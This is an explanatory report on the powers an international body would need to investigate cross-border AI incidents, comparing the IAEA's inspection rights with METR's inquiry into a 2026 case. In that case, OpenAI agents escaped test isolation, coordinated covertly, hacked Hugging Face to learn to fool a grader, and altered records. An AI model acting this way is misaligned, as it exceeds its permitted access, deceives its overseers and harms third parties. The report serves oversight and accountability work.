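# Investigation and verification powers an international body would need for AI incident reports

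## What would an international body be checking, and who can check it now?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted in a way that could have caused it. Some incidents cross borders, as when a company in one country trains and runs a system that harms people in another. No international body today has the legal power to find out what happened in such a case. Governments have granted similar powers to international bodies in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and material, and the World Health Organization (WHO) questions governments about rumored disease outbreaks.

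The gap drew attention in 2026. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, and OpenAI's agents attacked the platform of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the autumn, senior UN officials were asking for independent oversight, but they gave little detail about what the overseers could do.

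### Incidents, reports and rumors

The definition covers near misses as well as damage. Wei and Heim (2025) use the same boundary in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separating incidents from "issues", which are conditions in a system that could lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. For example, a model's tendency to carry on after an instruction to stop is an issue, while an occasion when it carries on and deletes a customer's files is an incident.

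Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of "AI incident" as of July 2025, and they did not offer their own as ready for use. Without an agreed definition, a government that must answer questions about "incidents" can always say that none occurred.

The study also leaves out security incidents, in which an outsider compromises the AI system. An investigating body could hardly exclude them. A bank loses the same money whether a thief hijacks an AI system or the system malfunctions, and on the first day nobody knows which has happened. A body with authority only over faults would therefore have to establish the cause before it could begin investigating.

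Here, a report is an account that someone gives to an authority and stands behind. It may come from the developer (the company or institution that trained the model), the victim, an employee or a government. A rumor is a claim in the press or online that nobody has put to an authority. This distinction is a poor guide to the truth, because developers have reasons to play events down in their reports and many rumors turn out to be right. A body that could act only on reports would learn only what people chose to tell it.

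### Three tasks that need different evidence

In an invented case, a bank in a small island state discovers that 4,000 transfers went to the wrong accounts overnight. A newspaper blames an "AI agent", an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The bank had hired a software contractor to tidy its customer records, and the contractor was using an agent from a developer on another continent.

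Verification means establishing whether the event happened as described. The bank's computer logs would show whether and when the transfers took place and which account made them. They would probably not show whether a person or an AI agent was using that account. To establish that, someone has to compare the logs with the developer's transcript of the agent's run, which records its instructions, its actions, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. Both sets of records also need a chain of custody, a documented history showing who held them and that nobody altered them, because the bank and the developer each have something to lose.

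If the two records match, the bank knows that the agent moved the money, but not why. The contractor may have written a careless instruction, the bank may have given the agent's account far more authority than it needed to tidy records, or the developer's training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks whatever stood in the way. A root-cause investigation establishes why an event happened and what technical and organizational conditions allowed it, and often finds that several such explanations are true. Investigators would want the contractor's settings, the developer's pre-release test results, and interviews with the people who made the decisions. They might also want to run the same model on the same task a few hundred times to see how often it goes wrong. For that, they would need access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least a developer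 willing to run the test under supervision.

Attribution means naming the system, company or state responsible. In the simple version of the story, the contractor's invoice is nearly enough to do this. But if someone had stolen the contractor's password, the transcript would show an agent following its user's instructions and might not show who that user was. Investigators would then need login records, payment details and network data, much of it held by firms that have nothing to do with AI. If the thief worked for a government, another government's intelligence service might have the best evidence and might not share it.

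The tasks can also conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that systems meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account are rare, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. People who expect a fine stop volunteering information. Wei and Heim studied reporting, and an investigator with legal powers depends less on volunteered information. Still, an engineer may say much less about a mistake to someone assigning blame than to someone looking for its cause, so an international body might have to keep the two jobs separate.

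### Evidence in one country, harm in another

In the invented case, the bank can hand over its logs the same day, but the rest of the evidence is abroad. Most commercial AI models run on computers that the developer owns or rents. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets back a result, while the developer keeps the transcript, the exact version of the model and its testing history. The exception is models with downloadable weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and whose developer may have no record of the run. Wei and Heim expect knowledge about AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain, so an investigator might need to approach several companies in several countries to reconstruct the events of one night.

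Only a few companies are involved. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described firms in the United States and China as at the forefront. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, refers to "information asymmetries" between the companies with expensive AI laboratories and the rest of the world, and notes that incidents can result from decisions made in several jurisdictions.

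A case like the island bank came up at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026. Someone asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Mottley answered yes to both, allAfrica (2026) reported. A government can cut off access on suspicion alone, but making a foreign company pay requires proof that the hack happened and that the company's agent did it. Barbados would have no ready way to get the evidence the company holds. Its courts can give orders to a bank in Bridgetown, but they would need help from the courts or government of the developer's own country to act against a developer with no office or property on the island.

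An international body faces the same difficulty. It has only the powers that states have granted it, normally in a treaty, and a state that stays out of the treaty has no obligations to it. Even the UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member only because states accepted its authority when they joined, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Treaties bind states, but private companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents, so a state that agreed to open its developers' records would usually need a domestic law requiring them to comply.

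Few states have joined many international AI agreements. The advisory body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. But an investigating body would most need the consent of the few states that host the big developers, and those states would have the most to hand over.

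### What exists now

The closest thing to an international record of AI incidents is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, the monitor entered its first phase in 2023 and tracks incidents reported in the press. The OECD started with news stories because companies and governments do not publicly disclose many incidents, and it acknowledges that media coverage probably captures only a small part of them. It is also developing a common reporting framework.

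The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* describes agents that took over a programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there. It has a short summary, an explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and labels for the industries and types of harm involved. The summary and explanation are both marked "AI generated", and a notice warns readers not to treat the page as the OECD's official view. Software has sorted newspaper articles into categories, which is useful for counting incidents and spotting patterns. But if the articles are wrong, the entry will be wrong too, and the monitor provides no way to question OpenAI or the people who run the site.

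Independent databases, such as the AI Incident Database, take submissions from the public and filter them. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an event. They also describe AI incident investigation as still immature. Compulsory reports go to national authorities instead. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, and the European duty had not yet taken effect.

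One of the UN's two newer bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts that the General Assembly established in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives. It first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and scheduled the release of a preliminary report for July 1. The panel has a mandate to assess evidence but no right to collect it, so it cannot require a developer to produce a transcript or a government to admit a team. The General Assembly could not easily change that with a stronger resolution, because its resolutions on matters like this are recommendations to states. It could tell the panel to ask for records, but it could not oblige anyone to supply them.

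The other body that the same resolution set up, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share lessons. In 2024, the advisory body had suggested that states use such a forum to tell each other, voluntarily, about AI incidents too big for their own agencies to handle.

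The AI agreements of autumn 2026 did not create an investigator either. On September 29, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) opens by stressing that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement, which does not legally oblige companies to open their records. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA replied that the call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

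Countries could put pressure on a developer without relying on its home government by setting conditions for selling in their markets. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market, and Mottley wanted the power to cut off a model to be a condition of sale. A country that buys AI services could in theory also require access to evidence, but one with a small market might not be able to enforce that requirement.

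### The calls for independent oversight

On September 7, Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that "we need independent verification" (quoted in Global Issues' *AI*, 2026). He urged the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on clear limits. By "verification" he meant checking that AI systems are safe, which is a wider task than checking whether a particular event took place. A week later he published an open letter asking host countries to verify what companies' AI systems can do and to require companies to report serious incidents. Of all the autumn's appeals, this came closest to naming a power, but the power would belong to national governments, mainly those of the United States and China. An island state with a damaged bank would still depend on one of them to pass on what it had learned.

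At the Barbados summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, backed by independent and credible oversight, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported. According to allAfrica, its elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

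None of these published elements is a power to demand an answer, send a team or read a log. Evaluating a model is also a different job from investigating an event. An evaluator can test a model in advance, on a schedule agreed with the developer, and repeat the test later if something goes wrong, whereas an investigator arrives after the damage and needs records from a specific time, which somebody may already have deleted. "Oversight" could cover both jobs, and the states that negotiate the framework will have to decide whether it does. They will do so under a new Secretary-General, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

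Drawing on bodies in other fields, negotiators could write four kinds of power into such a framework. The lightest is the request for clarification, a formal question that a state or company must answer within a set time. The second is a fact-finding mission, which sends a team to collect evidence and interview people where the event took place or where its records are kept. The third is access to logs and model weights, which would let investigators examine the system itself. They would probably do this through managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The fourth is an expert panel, which weighs the evidence it receives and judges the cause.

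## What did investigators need after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face. Few AI incidents have left such a full public record. The victim and the developer each published an account, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' transcripts. The researchers worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers had no legal powers, so the case suggests how far investigators can get when they depend entirely on a company's consent.

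### How two companies worked out what had happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The agents should have had no contact with each other or with the internet. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store inside OpenAI's research network, and agents also found a way to reach the internet through that store. Between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

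Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16, before it knew any of this background. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company used an AI model to reconstruct the sequence in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) later reported Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

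Within days of the attack, Hugging Face had verified it from its own logs, but the company did not know which model had carried it out. It could not tell whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into helping or had used one with downloadable weights. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

At first, neither company knew that OpenAI's systems were responsible for the attack. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. According to OpenAI,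 Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

The two companies worked out who was behind the attack by comparing their records, which they could do quickly because both were willing to share them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server address to OpenAI on its own, but the address alone would not have shown whether OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack or an outsider had taken over an OpenAI machine.

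### The terms of the outside inquiry

By the end of July, METR was calling on companies to log incidents like this one systematically. The Decoder reported that METR also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI on terms for its own inquiry.

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth.

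The agreement set out seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries, but the team did not examine three topics from METR's proposal: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned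 fixes.

OpenAI also set the period for METR's review, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that a model first gained administrator control of the software store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Almost all the records METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The period is reasonable for establishing what happened to Hugging Face, but much less useful for judging whether OpenAI could contain its models. It leaves out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and July 19, when agents took administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research network.

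Under these terms METR could verify the agents' actions and study their reasoning. Most of the root-cause investigation stayed with OpenAI.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

METR's evidence grew with each visit, and its appendix on the timeline shows how much the findings depended on that.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
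| August 5–6 | The same set of about 285 | 1.2 million | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but doubts about how well they had coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete account of the period in scope |

OpenAI had collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find agents that took part in an attack, but it does not show how many the search missed. On August 3, METR sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader records. OpenAI replied that gathering them would take substantial extra time, and they went ahead with the existing set on the understanding that METR would describe the gaps.

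After the second visit, METR warned that it probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated METR's analysis on a bigger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30%. OpenAI then offered a third visit and about 1,200 transcripts, including some METR already had. These were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that it now had slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

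With the fuller set, the researchers could see which agents had written and read each message, and so follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent had sent around a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Until the third visit, the researchers had mistaken this coordinator's name, PHASEONE, for a phase in a project. They also did not know until then that agents had succeeded in altering some of the records.

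If the inquiry had ended on July 31 as planned, METR would have published a report with no firm conclusions. If it had ended after the second visit, the account would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have left out the alterations. METR kept asking for more, but OpenAI could have refused at any point.

The final report answers most of the agreed questions well. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but most continued. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

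### What the researchers could not see or check

METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just hacked another company, but it prevented METR from doing the basic experiment of giving the model the same tasks again, or versions it could solve, to see whether the attack recurred. METR had to infer the agents' reasons from text the agents had written during one week in July.

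The researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI staff retrieved the datasets they requested. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate it.

The message-board records had a weaker chain of custody because OpenAI copied them on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator permissions over the system that held them. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. An inspector could hardly have arrived sooner, since OpenAI itself made the connection to Hugging Face only on July 20. To get a trustworthy copy, investigators would have needed a system that was already saving the records somewhere the agents could not reach.

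OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see the redacted material.

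Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process, and three researchers could read only a small part of them in six days. They handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

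The errors could also favor the agents under investigation. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face explained that it instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. METR hit similar filters at OpenAI until the company gave it access without them. A future investigator would want a capable model ready in advance, with such filters off and preferably from a developer that is not under investigation.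 The investigator would also need money to run the model. At METR's rate, analyzing about a week of agent activity cost more than many small regulators could easily spend on a single case.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI released its technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report is shorter, at 37 pages to METR's 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but it covers a longer period, from the first file that agents left in the software store in April to the shutdown of the main model in late July.

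OpenAI missed warnings over the longer period. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that someone had created an unauthorized user with lasting access. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

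OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it reflects badly on the company. Root-cause investigations are meant to find organizational causes like this one, but METR had no mandate to look into it. An outside investigator would have wanted to ask the on-call staff what they knew on June 27, who else heard about the alert, and whether anyone argued for stopping.

Earlier training is a plausible explanation for the agents' behavior, but only OpenAI has the records needed to test it. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that they had sometimes rewarded the behavior that later caused the trouble. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one run behind the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems, and their more serious kinds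 of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

Some of OpenAI's other findings reflect better on the company. In its tests, the safeguards it uses in products could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both claims may be right, but METR could not check them because safeguards and planned fixes were outside its scope.

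The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents could already generate the required answers within hours of setting up the message board, but wrongly expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that grader. METR and Redwood repeated this explanation to Forlini. It has more evidence than OpenAI's, because they quote the agents' reasoning and trace how the attack grew out of earlier efforts to fool the grader. The difference matters because a company that thinks its agents were after the answers might hide the answers better, which would have done little to prevent this attack.

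The reports also differ on the altered records. METR found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different records from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI overlooked the cases METR found. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it had no chance to ask about the difference.

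Other basic material is still missing. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The company's report also has no code excerpts, whereas Hugging Face's late-July technical account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics argued online that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI set the dates, held all the records and could cut the published text. It could decline to invite METR back, for this incident or the next. Yet it could tell the public that outsiders had examined the case. Some critics thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when it could not study the earlier period in which the agents had learned to work together. Others wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency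 that investigates plane crashes, and wanted a law requiring companies to admit them after serious incidents.

METR's own disclosures support part of this case. It acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and worried that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It wrote that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions. It argues that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, that OpenAI was forthcoming with staff and data, and that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

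METR's findings on the agreed questions look credible. It published conclusions that conflict with OpenAI's account and described the weaknesses of its evidence at length, which an investigator serving OpenAI's interests would have had little reason to do. But the critics have the stronger argument about scope, because METR agreed in advance not to assess the missed alerts, the training or the safeguards, the subjects on which OpenAI had most to lose. OpenAI's influence over what METR examined probably mattered more than its right to redact the findings.

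Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. METR's access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. According to Anthropic, the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. As written, these terms fix several problems with the OpenAI inquiry, especially the lack of time and the narrow period it covered. It is unclear whether the METR inquiry has led to public findings.

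In a separate project, METR also assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the conclusions themselves.

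## What can the IAEA demand, and what has it obtained?

METR's researchers saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. IAEA inspectors work under treaties that require nearly every government without nuclear weapons to admit them. People who want an international inspector for AI therefore often point to the agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of them, according to Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024).

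The IAEA has two jobs, under different treaties and with very different powers. Its safeguards inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons, and they can enter sites, read records and take samples. In its accident work, the agency mainly passes on warnings and arranges help, and it has no right to enter sites.

Wasil lists both inspections and emergency response among the functions an AI body might copy. The IAEA's strong powers all fall under safeguards, which are meant to catch governments hiding uranium, but most AI incidents look more like reactor accidents. An AI body modeled on the IAEA's accident rules would have no more right to see a transcript than METR had.

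### Counting material and visiting sites

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. Under the standard agreement of 1972, INFCIRC/153 (text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*), a state must count its nuclear material, report changes to the agency and keep the records for at least five years. If a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 30, its books should show 90. If a measurement finds only 88, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". The cause may be an imprecise scale, residue in the pipes or theft, and inspectors take their own measurements to help decide which.

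Inspectors check those books during routine inspections. They may see the records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance, but not the rest of the plant. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% (enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction). They can make some routine visits unannounced. The agreement also limits inspection time, allowing 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For comparison, METR's three researchers had at most 18 person-days in total at OpenAI.

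States keep some control over which inspectors enter and what information gets out. A government can reject individual inspectors, although the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, can consider repeated refusals. In the same agreement, the IAEA agrees to protect commercial secrets and to publish almost nothing it learns about a state without that state's consent. A state can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there.

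If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed points. The two sides must consult at once, but the agency gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". A dispute can go to arbitration, but if the Board decides that action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators. A state that refuses such a call is in breach, but nobody can force it to grant access.

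### Looking for what a state has not declared

Iraq was able to run a secret weapons program while its safeguards agreement was in force because inspectors mostly checked the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA cites the discovery of this program, along with later events in North Korea, as the reason it needed wider powers. In 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states can add to their safeguards agreements. By the end of 2025, an Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states.

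The protocol's "complementary access" lets inspectors go to any place on a nuclear site, and to other locations the state has declared, to look for undeclared material or resolve an inconsistency. They give 24 hours' written notice with their reasons. If they are already at the site for another inspection, two hours is enough, and in exceptional cases less. Before asking for access over an inconsistency, the agency must give the state a chance to explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

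The protocol lets inspectors take environmental samples at a location the state has never declared. They wipe surfaces or collect soil, water and plants, and laboratories search the samples for particles of nuclear material. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency at a neighboring location or in some other way. The protocol also allows sampling across a whole region, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

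If a government worries that inspectors will see a secret centrifuge design or a company's manufacturing process, it can ask for managed access. This limits what inspectors can see, for example by covering equipment unrelated to their question. The agency must still be able to answer that question. The protocol sets out this principle, and the government and the agency work out the practical details.

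When all this fails, the matter goes to the Board, which can report a state to the UN Security Council. Under the standard agreement, the Board can do this if the agency "is not able to verify" that no uranium was diverted to a bomb, once the state has had a reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Because the Board does not need proof of diversion, it can still report a government that keeps inspectors out. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's refusal to hand over logs could itself lead to a finding.

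### North Korea, 1993

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The chemistry of the agency's samples indicated several rounds of separation, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from the separation. Samples from those sites might have shown how much plutonium it had made.

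In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military. In March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires the safeguards agreements. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States the following year froze the plutonium program but put off the question of past production, and inspectors never examined the two sites.

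The agency had used chemical analysis of a few samples to establish that North Korea's declaration was wrong. It could not establish how much plutonium the country had, which was what other governments most needed to know. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. As of June 2025, the agency still had no access to the country and had to monitor it from a distance (UN News, 2025).

### Syria, 2007 to 2026

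In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the rubble and built a new one in its place. The agency asked to visit after the United States shared intelligence that the destroyed building had been a reactor, and Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. Inspectors found uranium particles and asked to return and to see three other locations that might be connected with the site. Syria refused, and maintained that the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one.

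The agency could have requested a special inspection in Syria. Olli Heinonen, who had recently been its head of safeguards, urged it to do so in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) and warned that its reluctance threatened its authority. The agency never made the request. After its experience with North Korea, it had reason to fear that a refusal would expose the power as ineffective, although leaving the power unused did little to help its credibility.

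In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site* (2025). The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action, and very little happened for more than a decade afterward.

In 2024, inspectors took samples at three locations linked to the case. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), the samples contained uranium that came from human activity, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access. On July 17, 2026, Syria told the agency about a site previously unknown to it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Inspectors arrived in August, after American diplomacy with both Syria and Israel. They had full access to the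 suspicious sites for the first time, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

Inspectors confirmed about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. In September the agency reported that Israel had bombed a reactor under construction in Syria and that its own outstanding questions were resolved, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) quotes slightly more cautious wording from the report. Under either wording, the agency's 2011 judgment about the site has held up well, though it was based on one visit, satellite images and information from other governments.

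That is encouraging for anyone who has to judge an AI incident from partial evidence. The later confirmation is harder to repeat with AI. It came 19 years after the bombing, after a change of government, and was possible because tons of uranium were still where Assad's officials had left them. If a developer deletes its logs, a more cooperative chief executive cannot recover them.

### Iran, 2025 to now

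The dispute with Iran began after inspectors found old particles of man-made uranium at places where Iran had declared no nuclear activity. Iran denied them access to two such places for months in 2020, then let them take samples after the Board passed a resolution. So pressure from the Board can work, but Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and its explanations for the particles never satisfied the agency.

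On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board cited undeclared material and activities at three locations and accused Iran of "sanitizing" places before inspectors could examine them. It demanded credible explanations, the current location of the material and equipment, documents, and access for sampling. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and 11 states abstained. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

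Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had been due that day at an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran had just told them about. They have never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

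Iran did grant some access afterwards. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran had also agreed on a process for returning to the bombed ones. That month the Board passed another resolution asking for full cooperation and information about the enriched uranium, and Iran canceled the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026.

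In June 2026 the Board again demanded complete information on Iran's stocks and facilities, and all the access needed to check it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, repeats that the agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted material. A year after Iran was found in breach, the Board was still putting off deciding when to report formally to the Security Council and what to say.

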